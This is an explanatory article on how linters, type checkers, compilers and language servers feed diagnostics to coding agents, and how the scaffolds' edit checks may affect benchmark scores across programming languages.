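# Compiler, type-checker and language-server feedback for coding agents, and what it does to scores across programming languages

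## What can a compiler, type checker or language server tell an agent that a Python linter cannot?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model itself only produces text, so a separate program, the scaffold, gives it a set of tools, runs the commands it writes and puts the results into its next prompt. Benchmarks test agents on repairing faults or adding features in existing projects, and scores differ between programming languages. Part of the difference may come from the scaffold. Some widely used scaffolds were developed around Python tasks and checked each edit with a Python linter, a lightweight tool that usually inspects one file at a time. Java, Go and Rust have compilers and other tools that can report far more.

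A coding agent works in a loop: it edits code, observes the result and repairs any faults. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) describes a small version of this loop for Eiffel. A program runs a checker over a faulty routine, puts the compilation or verification error into the prompt beside the code, inserts the model's replacement and runs the checker again. Each bug got up to ten attempts, and each failed replacement became the starting point for the next attempt. A diagnostic is an error or warning that a tool attaches to a place in the code without running the program. An agent can miss a fault because no tool produces a diagnostic for it, or because the diagnostic never reaches the prompt.

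### A renamed field, from parser to compiler

Suppose an agent renames a field in one file and leaves a second file as it was. In Python the result might look like this:

```python
# customer.py
class Customer:
    def __init__(self, name: str, email: str) -> None:
        self.name = name
        self.contact = email      # formerly self.email

# invoice.py
from customer import Customer

def address_line(c: Customer) -> str:
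    return c.name + " <" + c.email + ">"
```

The field that holds the e-mail address is now named `contact`, but `address_line` still reads `email`. Neither file is wrong on its own, so the case is a useful test of the tools.

Both files get through the parser, the first stage of nearly all these tools. It turns a file's text into a syntax tree and fails if the text breaks the language's grammar, for example because a bracket is missing.

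A linter searches source text for syntax errors, undefined names or style faults, usually one file at a time. Flake8, the Python linter that the scaffold SWE-agent ran after edits, combines error checks from a smaller program, Pyflakes, with style checks. Pyflakes parses each file without importing it and examines its syntax tree separately, which makes it fast but, as its developers acknowledge, limits what it can check. In `invoice.py` it finds an import for `Customer` and a parameter called `c`. Every name is defined, so it reports nothing. It would also report nothing if both pieces of code were in one file, because it does not work out what kind of object `c` is. If the agent had mistyped the parameter and written `cc.email`, Pyflakes would have reported an undefined name. Much of what a linter reports has little to do with whether the program works. *Understanding Python Linters through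 a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 71 of Flake8's 127 rules as style, 23 as misuse of objects and 12 as wrong syntax.

A type checker verifies that a program uses values consistently with their types. Python has several, all optional, and one of them, mypy, finds the fault. It reads the annotations (`: Customer`, `-> str`), follows the import into the other file and looks for the attribute there. The message would be `"Customer" has no attribute "email"`, with the error code `attr-defined`, going by the pattern in mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*. Mypy uses the same error code when a program imports a name that the other module no longer defines, so it would also catch a renamed class, which Pyflakes would not.

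But the diagnostic depends on the annotations. Mypy's *Getting started* explains that mypy does not check unannotated functions by default, and that on an existing Python codebase "it will most likely report little to no errors". Deleting the two annotations from `address_line` makes the message disappear. Mypy has an option to check unannotated functions, but it would not help here because `c` would still have no known type. Python also runs the program whatever mypy reports.

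The line between linters and type checkers is partly a matter of convention. Yang and colleagues count mypy, a type checker, as one of their five linters. It has only 70 rules, but 47 of them concern misuse of objects, and 46 have no counterpart in the other four tools. Flake8, the simpler tool, is not clearly faster than mypy. On 1,000 GitHub projects, Yang and colleagues measured running times from 0.05 to 5.5 seconds for Flake8 and from 0.06 to 2 seconds for mypy, depending on which rules they enabled. Some of mypy's speed may come from skipping unannotated functions.

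JavaScript has no compile-time types, and reading a property that does not exist yields `undefined` without raising an error, even at run time. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its checker treats the same expression as an error. TypeScript's *The Basics* lists this as error 2339, which for the invoice would read `Property 'email' does not exist on type 'Customer'`. The message sometimes includes the fix. In an example from the TypeScript handbook, the misspelling `heigth` produces the question "Did you mean 'height'?" Missing annotations do less damage than in Python because strict checking reports an error when a parameter has no annotation and the checker cannot infer its type. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists strict checking as on by default.

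Checks across files take longer than checks within one. Microsoft notes that a compiler can mostly parse each file independently, while type-checking has complex dependencies between files. A full build of the Visual Studio Code editor took 125.7 seconds under TypeScript 6 and takes 10.6 seconds under version 7. For a project that size, a full check after every edit would hardly be practical for an agent at two minutes each, but perhaps would be at ten seconds.

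A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. In a statically typed language, where types can be checked before the program runs, the compiler normally does this checking. For the renamed field, the Go and Rust compilers would each report that the customer type has no field of the old name, point to the line in the invoice code and produce no program. Both languages require types on the parameters of ordinary functions, so the agent cannot lose this error message by leaving out an annotation. TypeScript's compiler, `tsc`, also reports the error, but it still writes out JavaScript with the types erased unless the project sets `noEmitOnError`. Compilers also catch other faults, including some that linters catch. For example, Go's compiler rejects unused imports, which Pyflakes often reports in Python.

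Even a Go compiler can fail to report an error caused by the renamed field. If the two files belong to different packages and the agent builds only the package it edited, the build succeeds, because Go compiles that package and its imports but not the packages that import it. The agent has to build the whole project to get the error. Go's standard template library also looks up fields by name while the program runs, so the program still compiles if an invoice template uses the old field name.

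### When a test reveals the fault instead

In Python without a type checker, the fault shows up when a test runs the line in `address_line` with a real `Customer` and Python raises an `AttributeError`. A test that uses a mock, a stand-in object that accepts any attribute name, may still pass. In JavaScript the line runs without an error and the function returns `Ada <undefined>`, so a test fails only if it compares the text. In Go and Rust the test program has to compile before it can run, so every test in the affected package fails at once, including tests unrelated to invoices.

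Running the tests in a TypeScript project may or may not check the types. Jest, a common test runner, supports TypeScript through Babel, which converts the code to plain JavaScript by stripping out the types. Jest's *Getting Started* warns that Jest does not type-check tests run this way; a developer who wants that has to use the add-on `ts-jest` or run `tsc` separately. Several other test runners strip types in the same way. An agent working in a statically typed language can therefore pass the full test suite without seeing a type error that one more command would have shown.

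### Language servers and their protocol

A language server is a background program that analyses a project and supplies the results to an editor or an agent on request. It often contains the language's own type checker. The Language Server Protocol (LSP) is the standard message format for this exchange. *LSPRAG* (Go, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before LSP, the code editors Eclipse and Visual Studio Code needed separate Java plug-ins that each implemented the same analysis. Microsoft based the protocol on its experience with servers for C# and TypeScript, and Visual Studio Code (2016) presented it as the common layer for marking errors, refactoring and jumping to definitions. By 2026 the official site listed 302 servers and 65 clients, according to Schena and colleagues. An agent's scaffold can act as a client in place of the editor.

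An editing session, on the account in Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol*, goes as follows.

1. Client and server first announce their capabilities, since not every server supports every feature.
2. The client opens a file and sends `didOpen`. From then on the valid text is the one the client holds in memory, and the copy on disk no longer counts.
3. The client changes the text and sends `didChange`. The server updates its analysis.
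4. The server sends `publishDiagnostics`, a list of errors and warnings with their positions.
5. The client may send a `definition` request with a file and a cursor position. In Microsoft's C++ example the request gives line 3, character 12 of `use.cpp`, and the response gives line 0, characters 4 to 11 of `provide.cpp`, which is where the definition stands.
6. The client may send a `references` request for the same kind of position. GenLSP, a library for writing language servers, describes this as resolving references across the whole project.
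7. The client sends `didClose`, and the copy on disk counts again.

LSP messages refer to files and cursor positions, not syntax trees or compiler symbols. Microsoft attributes part of the protocol's success to this choice, because a cursor position means the same thing in every language. The choice also means that LSP doesn't guarantee how deeply a server analyzes code. The Visual Studio Code team built its first prototypes around linters, and a server that only wraps a single-file linter can implement the protocol as correctly as one with a full type checker. Knowing that a language has a language server is therefore less informative than knowing what the server checks.

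When the agent renames the field in the customer file, the error appears in the invoice file, so a scaffold that passes on diagnostics only for the edited file would show the agent no errors. The protocol provides for this case. In the copy of the specification kept by the Dart programming-language project, a server can declare that an edit in one file may change the diagnostics of another. The specification describes this as common for programming languages and "typically uncommon for linters". Such a server can attach the diagnostics of related files to its response, and some servers can report on the whole project.

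In step 4, the server pushes its list whenever it finishes, so a scaffold that checks for diagnostics too early may treat an unfinished analysis as a clean one. Version 3.17 of the protocol added requests that let the client ask for a given file's diagnostics when it chooses. This suits an agent, which needs an answer before its next step, more than a person watching underlines appear on a screen.

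Steps 5 and 6 are code navigation, which differs from diagnostics in purpose and usually in timing. Before the rename, a `references` request on `email` would have returned the line in the invoice file, and the agent could have changed both files together, avoiding the error. After the rename, the same request on `contact` misses that line because `c.email` no longer refers to anything, so the agent needs a diagnostic to find it. LSPRAG, which generates unit tests for Java, Go and Python, uses both navigation and diagnostics. It gives the model the definitions that a piece of code depends on, then repairs the generated test from the server's diagnostics until the errors disappear or it reaches its limit on attempts. Go and colleagues chose diagnostics over compilation for this loop because compiling takes time and a half-written project often does not compile. Navigation and diagnostics are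 both weaker in unannotated Python, because a server that cannot tell what `c` is can neither link `c.email` to the class nor report it as missing.

### Four routes to the agent

A report can reach the model's prompt in any of four ways.

1. The scaffold runs a check automatically after each edit and appends the result to the model's next observation. This is an edit check. The agent sees the report without having to request it, but it sees only what the scaffold's designers chose to run, for the languages they had in mind.
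2. The scaffold offers a tool, such as one that returns diagnostics or references from a language server, and the agent decides whether to call it. The server must also have started and indexed the project by then.
3. The agent types a build or checking command into the shell: `tsc`, `mypy`, `go build ./...` or `cargo check`, the last being Rust's command for checking a project without building it. Microsoft already describes AI agents running `tsc` and reading its errors as part of ordinary development.
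4. The agent runs the tests, and they fail to compile. It asked for test results and received type errors. Go and Rust work this way, Python does not, and TypeScript does only if the test runner checks types.

The third and fourth routes need no language-specific support from the scaffold, only a shell and an installed toolchain. An agent in a Go project may therefore get the compiler's full report on the renamed field even if its scaffold has no edit check for Go. In an unannotated Python project, the same agent gets the linter's edit check after every change but learns nothing about `c.email` until a test executes the line.

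## Did agents built for Python leave other languages without edit checks?

SWE-agent, a scaffold that Princeton researchers released in 2024, checked edits only to Python files. Other teams then used it to test models on Java, Go, Rust and other languages, and the changes they list include no replacement for the check. Two other scaffolds, Aider and OpenHands, began checking edits in many languages that year, but outside Python they looked only for syntax errors. How much this matters depends on how useful the Python check was and whether agents ran compilers on their own.

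### The edit command in SWE-agent

In SWE-agent, the model reads a file through a viewer that shows 100 numbered lines at a time. It edits the file by giving a first line, a last line and the replacement text. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues explain in *SWE-agent* (2024) that the scaffold writes the change into the file and then runs Flake8 on that file alone. The command ignores the project's own Flake8 settings and checks for only eight error codes.

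| Code | What it catches |
|---|---|
| F821 | a name that nothing defines |
| F822 | an undefined name in `__all__`, the module's list of exports |
| F831 | two parameters of one function with the same name |
| E111 | indentation that is not a multiple of four spaces |
| E112 | a missing indented block, for example after an `if` |
| E113 | indentation where Python expects none |
| E999 | code that Python cannot parse |
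| E902 | a file that Flake8 cannot read |

If Flake8 prints nothing, the edit stays and the agent sees the new text around the changed lines. If it prints anything, the scaffold reverts the edit and shows the errors, the rejected code, and the original code. When the developers left out the errors, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected code, it repeated the same command more often. Without the original code, it had to look back several turns and sometimes based the next edit on a faulty copy.

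All eight codes concern a single file and none concerns attributes, so the check would miss the renamed e-mail field from the previous section. The check also depends on the file being clean beforehand, because any output counts against the edit. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues assumed this of the benchmark's projects and report that they verified it. The assumption would not hold for Python in general. By their description, a file indented by two spaces would trigger E111 at every edit.

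The instructions that the model receives with the command mention a check only for Python files. On the project's website, Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)* describes a linter that blocks an edit if the code is not syntactically correct. It doesn't name a language, so a reader could easily assume the check applies to other languages too.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues admit that the check forces some edits into a particular order. In their example from pvlib, a Python library for modelling solar power, the model deleted the parameter `orientation_strategy` from the head of a function whose body still used it. Flake8 reported an undefined name twice, and the scaffold put the parameter back. To remove the parameter, the model had to delete its uses first, or delete the parameter and its uses in one edit. A single edit was impractical because the function was too long for the viewer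 to show at once.

The same rule would be much more restrictive if it used a compiler. Renaming a field that two files use always breaks the build between the first edit and the second. If a scaffold reverted every edit that left the project unable to compile, the agent would be pushed to add the new field, move each use over to it, and then delete the old field, instead of renaming it directly. So a designer who wanted an edit check for Go or Rust couldn't just replace Flake8 with `go build`. The check would also have to report errors without reverting the edit.

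### What the check was worth

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues measured the edit check's effect on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks from Python projects. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of the tasks with the check and 15.0% without it. It resolved 10.3% when the edit command was removed and the model had to change files with ordinary shell tools.

The difference that the check made is nine tasks, 54 against 45. If the two figures came from separate random samples of 300, the standard error of the difference would be

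√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. But both runs used the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat sharper. The error then depends on how many tasks one run resolved and the other did not. The two totals do not reveal that number, but other figures in the paper give an idea of it. The team ran the full configuration six times. A single run resolved 17.94% of tasks on average, and at least one of two runs resolved 23.89%. Two identical runs therefore disagreed on 2 × (23.89 − 17.94) = 11.9% of tasks, about 36 of the 300. If the runs with and without the check disagreed on as many, the standard error is √36 = 6 tasks, or 2 points, and a 95% interval for the gain stretches from about −1 to +7 points.

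Still, the check probably did help GPT-4 Turbo on these 300 tasks. The six repeat runs scored between 17.33% and 18.67%, all clearly above the 15.0% scored without it. But one run without the check is weak evidence that it helps on other tasks, and no evidence that it helps other models.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the linter's report from that of the revert. Switching the check off removed both, so the agent got no error message and kept any broken code it had written. Some or all of the three points may come from undoing bad edits, which a scaffold could do without telling the model what went wrong. The result is therefore less direct evidence about whether diagnostics help agents than it appears.

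Broken edits were common. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, the linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs. Those runs had a median of three rejected edits and a maximum of 33. An attempt at editing ended in a valid edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one rejection. The model made about two rejected edits in a row before recovering, or between five and six before giving up and doing something else.

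Yang, Jimenez and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, sort 248 failed runs by cause. It attributed 23.4% of them to loops of failing edits from which the agent did not recover. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of cases in a validation set of only 15. The linter was on in all these runs. It kept broken code out of the project, but a model that could not identify the error could still use up its budget on rejected edits.

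On short tasks, SWE-agent did no worse in languages without the check, though one might expect it to if the check gave Python a large advantage. HumanEvalFix has 164 small debugging problems in each of several languages, with one faulty file per problem. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of them in Python, 89.7% in JavaScript and 87.9% in Java. These differences are well within sampling error. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues kept the configuration the same except for the worked example in the prompt, which they wrote for each language.

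These problems barely test whether the safeguard helps, though. The whole file fits in the viewer, most successful runs take fewer than ten turns, and scores near 90% leave little room for a safeguard to raise them. There is also no second file that an edit could break.

### What the ports changed

The first Java version appeared within months. Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench-java*, collected 91 repair tasks from six Java projects and ran SWE-agent on them with five models. The best, DeepSeek-V2, resolved nine. They write that they implemented SWE-agent "rather hastily", without configuring a runtime environment for every task, and that this may have lowered the scores. The paper does not discuss the linter. If they left SWE-agent's edit command unmodified, it would have accepted any Java text, including a file with a missing brace.

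ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, followed with a larger port. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. To run models on it, the team adapted three systems designed for Python and listed the changes to each.

The team lists four changes to SWE-agent, which it renamed MSWE-agent: it rewrote the prompts for the new languages, shortened overly long command output, told Git to ignore compiled files to keep them out of the patch, and repaired commands that crashed or never finished in some languages. For OpenHands, renamed MopenHands, it also rewrote the prompts and excluded compiled files, and it fixed several bugs. One bug turned tabs into spaces when the agent produced its patch, so the patch no longer applied. The team notes that this fix was especially important for Go, which conventionally uses tabs for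 indentation.

Neither list contains a linter, a compiler run or a type check. The README in ByteDance Seed's *MSWE-agent* repository adds only that the port starts from SWE-agent's version of July 2024. It is unclear whether Flake8 still ran after edits in the port, but this matters only for Python tasks, because the original command never checked Java or Go files. Unless the team made a change it did not list, those languages had no edit check. If Flake8 still ran, Python had a check that the other languages lacked.

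The third system, Agentless, takes the model through fixed steps, so it is not an agent in the usual sense. The model finds the faulty code and writes several candidate patches, and the system chooses among them by running tests. The team dropped the last step in the multilingual version because setting up such tests across languages was cumbersome. That version therefore lacks feedback from running code, which is a bigger loss than a linter. The team used tree-sitter, a parsing library with grammars for many languages, to extract functions and classes for the prompt, not to check edits.

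*Multi-SWE-bench* rightly acknowledges "substantial room for improvement, particularly in language-specific adaptation". The tab bug shows that poor adaptation can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the model. The missing edit check is a much less likely explanation for the overall pattern of scores. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MSWE-agent resolved 45.8% of Python tasks and 5.4% of Go tasks, and a gain of three or even seven points is small compared with that 40-point gap.

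### Aider and OpenHands

Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, had a broader check before either port existed. Aider's *Linting code for LLMs with tree-sitter* (May 2024) explains that the tool parses the file with tree-sitter after each edit. Where the text breaks the grammar, tree-sitter adds an error node to the syntax tree and continues parsing, and Aider collects the lines containing these nodes. It leaves the edit in place and asks the user whether the model should attempt a fix. If so, the model receives a report and tries again, several times if necessary.

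An ordinary linter such as Flake8 prints a file name, a line number and a short message. Aider's developers found that language models handle line numbers badly and are often off by one, even when given a fully numbered listing. Aider's report therefore shows each faulty line inside the function or class that contains it. SWE-agent's message also shows the model the code, not just a position in it.

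Aider's *Supported languages* lists built-in linters for Java, Go, Rust, TypeScript, C, C++ and many other languages, so agents of this generation did not all limit edit checks to Python. But Aider checks Python more thoroughly. OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics*, a comparison of several agents' source code by the developers of another agent, finds that Aider also passes Python files to Python's own compile function, which catches syntax errors that tree-sitter may miss, and then to Flake8, limited to a few codes for fatal errors. Aider therefore reports an undefined variable in Python. In Go, the same mistake is syntactically valid, so Aider's built-in linter accepts it, although the Go compiler would reject it.

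Users can close this gap. According to Aider's *Linting and testing*, they can set their own lint command, which must accept the names of the edited files. A compiler that works on whole projects, such as `cargo check`, therefore needs a small wrapper script. Aider can also run a test command without arguments after each change, so a user could run the build that way. A benchmark run with default settings would have neither a custom lint command nor a test command.

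In July 2024, OpenHands, then called OpenDevin, merged a version of Aider's linter, which supports many languages. neubig (2024) had proposed this in June in *Aider-inspired linting functionality*, describing the project's existing linting as "rudimentary". Another contributor suggested pre-commit, a tool that runs whatever checks a project has already set up for its own developers. Pre-commit would have given a Rust or TypeScript project much stronger checks than a parser can, but it required installing each project's linters before the agent could start, and the contributor raised the setup time as a difficulty.

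An exchange in the same thread shows how little a bare parser error may convey. A contributor who was testing the new linter had the agent write a small Ruby function:

```ruby
def print_hello_world()
  puts 'Hello World'
```

The linter rejected it and pointed to the first line without describing the fault. The contributor wrongly concluded that Ruby did not allow the parentheses, and complained that the agent repeated its bad code, whereas with Python it made the fix after a similar hint. The function lacks the keyword `end`, and the agent's second attempt, which the contributor quotes, adds it, so the agent fixed a fault the contributor had missed. A Ruby interpreter would have reported an unexpected end of input, which is far more useful than a line number.

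OpenHands later moved its editing tools into a separate package, whose listed features include tree-sitter analysis and "Python-specific linting support". OpenHands has since archived that package and moved the file editor into its Agent SDK. *Multi-SWE-bench* used a version of OpenHands from after the July merge, so MopenHands may have had a syntax check for some of the new languages. The list of changes does not show whether that check was switched on.

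### Can the agent run the build itself?

An agent with a shell can run a build without help from its scaffold. If it does so after its edits, it loses very little by not having an edit check.

Agents' behaviour in Python suggests that they might find errors in other languages by running the code, even without a built-in edit check. In the SWE-agent runs that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues analysed, the two most frequent actions from the fifth turn on were editing a file and running Python. The agent typically wrote a script that reproduced the problem, changed the code and ran the script again. Sometimes, after an edit to one function, the script failed in another function that called it, and the agent looked there. In Go or Rust, the same habit would bring up compiler errors.

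ByteDance Seed's list of changes is also weak evidence that the agent built projects in languages such as C and C++. The team had to keep compiled files out of the patches for these languages. The agent may have produced those files by building the project, but they could also have been in the prepared container images from the start.

An agent can compile a Java project only if the machine has the right Java version, the build tool and the project's dependencies. In SWE-bench-java, Zan and colleagues did not provide these for every task, so an agent without them would have had to work out the setup alone. The researchers' own experience suggests that this can be hard. They had to identify the build tool, Java version and compile command for each issue, and ended up with 308 of 1,979 candidates that they had verified to compile. They also found that applying a patch to an already compiled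 project sometimes broke the build, so they wrote test commands for individual projects to avoid this. In Python, the agent could at least use Flake8, which needs only the file it checks.

*Multi-SWE-bench* is a fairer test because ByteDance Seed built a container for each task with the project's dependencies inside. Even so, the agent has to request a build, whereas an edit check runs automatically. Each request uses up a turn, and the example configuration in the MSWE-agent repository allows 50 model calls per task. MSWE-agent also cuts long output, so the model could miss an important build error. A failed build leaves the faulty edit in the file, but this is less of a handicap than it may sound, because agents often got stuck on rejected edits in Python.

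The agent also has to decide to run a build, and the prompt may affect whether it does. SWE-agent normally shows the model a complete worked example before the task begins. When Yang, Jimenez and colleagues left the example out, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% to 16.3%, and for a simpler agent that had only a shell it fell from 11.0% to 7.3%. These are differences of five and eleven tasks, so the exact sizes mean little, but a model that has just been shown an example with `python` run after every edit is plausibly more likely to do the same and less likely to run `cargo check`. ByteDance Seed rewrote the prompts for each language and may have corrected for this.

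Counting how many edits agents follow with a build, a type check or a test run in each language would show whether they underuse compilers in statically typed languages. Nobody seems to have published such a count for 2025 or 2026, so either answer is still a guess. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues' figures on editing and running cover only Python and a model from 2023.

### Edit checks in newer scaffolds

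More recent scaffolds vary in how they handle edit checks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs no check after an edit in any language, according to OpenOxide. It relies on the commands the model chooses to run and on the resulting build errors and test failures. OpenOxide regards this as a deliberate choice, based on the assumption that the model writes mostly correct code and tests it when in doubt. Such a scaffold gives Python no built-in advantage. Any advantage in feedback then comes from a language's toolchain and the agent's habits, which should favor Go and Rust over Python.

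The same holds for scaffolds that offer the model only a shell, because they have no edit command to attach a check to. The model changes files with general tools such as `sed`. This was a serious handicap in 2024, when the shell-only agent in Yang, Jimenez and colleagues' experiments resolved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite, against 18.0% for SWE-agent with its full set of tools. The handicap came largely from GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with making edits at all, and current models are much better at this. A check that mainly caught bad indentation and stray brackets has probably lost most of its value since then.

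Other projects still check every edit, and with stronger tools. OpenCode, an open-source agent, supports more than 30 language servers and appends their errors to the result of each edit. On a smaller scale, hawk's *lint* (2026) package picks a tool by file extension, such as `go vet` or `gofmt` for Go, ESLint for JavaScript and Ruff for Python, and runs it on the file that the agent has just changed. This can produce false errors in Go, because `go vet` checks types and, when run on one file of a larger package, reports names defined in the other files as undefined.

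## What do language servers add, and do agents use it?

Several current agents can connect to a language server, but usually only after the user installs and configures it. It is less clear whether the connection helps. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) compared language-server navigation with plain text search. Claude models mostly ignored the server when looking for the file to change, used it about half the time when listing references, and renamed functions less reliably with it than with text search.

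### How agents connect to a server

Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, uses language servers to check edits. According to the company's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)*, Hermes parses the file after each write, which takes microseconds. If the syntax is clean, it sends the new text to the language server and compares the diagnostics with those from before the edit. The agent sees only the new diagnostics, so hundreds of old type errors in a project don't fill the prompt. The edit stays in place whatever the server reports, which avoids the ordering problem that SWE-agent's reverts caused.

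The check delays the agent very little. After an edit, Hermes waits for the language server only until the whole call has taken about 80 milliseconds, and a server that is already running usually replies in 10 to 90. If the reply comes later, Hermes attaches it to the next tool result, with a note naming the file whose edit caused the errors. If the model gives its final answer while a check is still running, Hermes waits up to five seconds and passes on any errors before accepting the answer.

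Showing only new errors may hide some that the agent caused. If Hermes checks only the edited file, it misses the error that the renamed e-mail field causes in `invoice.py`. When the agent later edits `invoice.py` for another reason, the comparison filters out that error because it was there before the edit. Nous Research lists project-wide problems among those that Hermes reports but does not explain how Hermes handles this case.

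*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent that uses language servers for navigation and editing. OpenDev starts one server per language when the agent first asks about a file in that language, and restarts it if it crashes. Its tools accept a name such as `Customer.email` and look up its position in the file, so the model does not have to supply line numbers. They also cache the server's answers under a hash of the file's text, so a repeated question about an unchanged file needs no new request.

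OpenDev has six language-server tools. They find a symbol, find its references, rename it, replace a function's body, and insert code before or after a symbol. None returns diagnostics, so the agent has to run a compiler or the tests to learn of a type error.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a language-server tool that reports type errors and warnings after each edit. The model can also call it to find definitions, references and callers. The tool stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the language and, separately, the language server. It does not work in Anthropic's cloud sessions. For ordinary searches on macOS and Linux, Claude Code uses `find` to look for file names and `grep` to look for text inside files.

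GitHub lists nine language-server operations for its Copilot CLI, including renaming but not diagnostics. The user again has to install the server. GitHub says that Copilot CLI uses a server instead of text search whenever it can, and that this saves tokens, but gives no figures. Without a server, the agent may unpack a Java library and search its compiled files to work out how to call it, according to a GitHub blog post. OpenAI's Codex CLI had no built-in support for language servers as of version 0.125.0, though other developers had built bridges to them, according to *LSP Integration for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

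Other agents lie in between. In Docker's agent, the model has to request diagnostics, and Docker instructs it to do so after every change. Kiro's *Code intelligence* describes a built-in symbol search for 18 languages that uses tree-sitter and needs no language server, but finding references and getting diagnostics require one.

A benchmark run of Claude Code or Copilot CLI on a fresh machine with default settings would therefore include no language server. Unless the testers installed one, published scores for these agents mostly can't show what a language server adds.

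### Where the connection fails

Hermes automatically installs language servers for Python, TypeScript and Go, but users must install those for Rust, Java and C++ themselves. Many servers also run the project's code, which is a security risk. Rust's server, rust-analyzer, runs `cargo check`, which executes the project's build scripts, and the Java server evaluates the project's build files. Hermes therefore skips the Rust, Go and Java servers in directories the user has not marked as trusted. It still runs pyright, a type checker and language server for Python, with safer settings, and usually the TypeScript server too. Hermes does not automatically trust scheduled jobs, so an unattended agent may receive type errors in Python but at most syntax errors in Rust.

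A newly started server may also have nothing to report yet. Nous Research says most servers take one to three seconds to start, but rust-analyzer takes ten or more on a new project, and TypeScript takes up to a minute on a project of 10,000 files. The first edit in a Rust project can come back without diagnostics because the server is still indexing. TypeScript 7's faster compiler does not shorten the wait, because Hermes installs version 6. Version 7 lacks a file that Hermes's TypeScript server needs.

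To avoid outdated results, Hermes accepts only diagnostics that the server produced for the current version of the file. It allows five seconds each for the checks before and after an edit. If the server takes longer, Hermes reports no data and by default stops using that server for the project until someone restarts it. Edits then silently get only the syntax check. One slow reply can therefore end type checking for the rest of a session, and an agent would be wrong to take the absence of errors as a good sign.

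Anthropic warns that language servers such as rust-analyzer and pyright may use a lot of memory on large projects, and that a badly configured server may report a repository's own packages as missing. It says these false errors do not stop Claude from editing code. They could still waste turns if the model tries to fix correct imports.

OpenCode can append language-server errors to the result of each edit, but no longer does so by default. OpenCode's *LSP Servers* now describes the feature as "not always a net positive", because servers can get out of sync with the files, use memory and slow the agent down. In what appears to be an earlier version of the page, servers started automatically. In version 2, according to OpenCode, the file tools do not use language servers at all. The developers recommend that the agent run the project's linter and type checker from the command line instead.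 They publish no measurements to support this advice, but it avoids most of these problems because a command-line check reads the files from disk and finishes before the agent continues.

### Finding the file to change

Xu tested navigation without diagnostics. The agent could read and edit files but not run code, and Xu varied only its search tools:

- text search with `grep`;
- a language server that returned definitions, references and a file's symbols;
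- both, with a free choice between them;
- both, with an instruction to use the server first.

Xu also planned a version with a static map of the repository but did not run it. The models, from strongest to weakest, were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The main measure is tokens-to-success, the average number of tokens in successful runs:

tokens-to-success = tokens used in all successful runs ÷ number of successful runs

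Token figures exclude failed runs, so a method that solves only the easy tasks can appear to use few tokens. Xu therefore says that a token figure should always appear with the method's success rate.

In the simplest test, the agent had to name the file that needed changing. Xu used six issues from requests, a Python library for sending web requests, and ran each model three times on each issue with each set of tools. Opus found the right file every time with either tool alone.

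| Model | Tokens, text search only | Tokens, server only | Difference | Server use when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% | 4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% | 6% |

Opus was probably right to ignore the server here, because the issue usually names the relevant function and one text search finds it. When Xu instructed Opus to use the server first, it still made 51 text searches and only four server requests. Its success rate fell to 89%, or two failures in 18 runs. Since Opus barely used the server, those failures may well be chance rather than evidence for Xu's conclusion that forcing the server on the agent backfires.

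The table is thin evidence for Xu's view that a server helps weak models and burdens strong ones. The paper gives no success rates for Sonnet and Haiku on this task, despite its own rule, so Haiku could have used fewer tokens because it failed on the issues that need the most. The token counts also seem too low. Opus made about three searches per run, so a total that includes the whole prompt at every turn should be well above 920. The count may leave out text that the provider had cached, and including it could change the percentages.

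These runs also used python-lsp-server, which turned out to miss many references. Xu switched to pyright for the later tests.

### Listing references

Text search has an obvious weakness when the agent needs every call to a function, because it also returns comments, strings and unrelated functions with the same name. Xu asked the models to list the call sites of five functions in requests. Precision is the share of listed sites that are correct, recall is the share of correct sites that the agent listed, and F1 combines the two. The results for Opus were:

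| Search tools | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Server only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
| Free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |
| Server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 1,499 |

The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, the same server the agent was using. Any site the agent copied from pyright's list therefore counted as correct, and any real call that text search found but pyright missed counted as an error. Xu acknowledges that an answer key taken from a language server leaves out whatever the server misses. The server's advantage in precision is still believable, since a server that resolves names should return fewer false matches than a text search.

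Recall might have fallen a third short because of the answer key. Pyright's references normally include import lines, which are not calls. If the key included them and the agents listed only calls, every agent would appear to miss the same sites. Xu instead attributes the missing third to agents that don't search thoroughly enough. But with text search, all three models had the same F1 to three decimal places, and models of such different strength are unlikely to be careless to exactly the same degree.

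Opus used 19% more tokens in the server-only runs because the server returned only file names and line numbers. The agent had to open the files to see the code, whereas `grep` prints the matching line. Sonnet used 12% more tokens and Haiku used 7% fewer.

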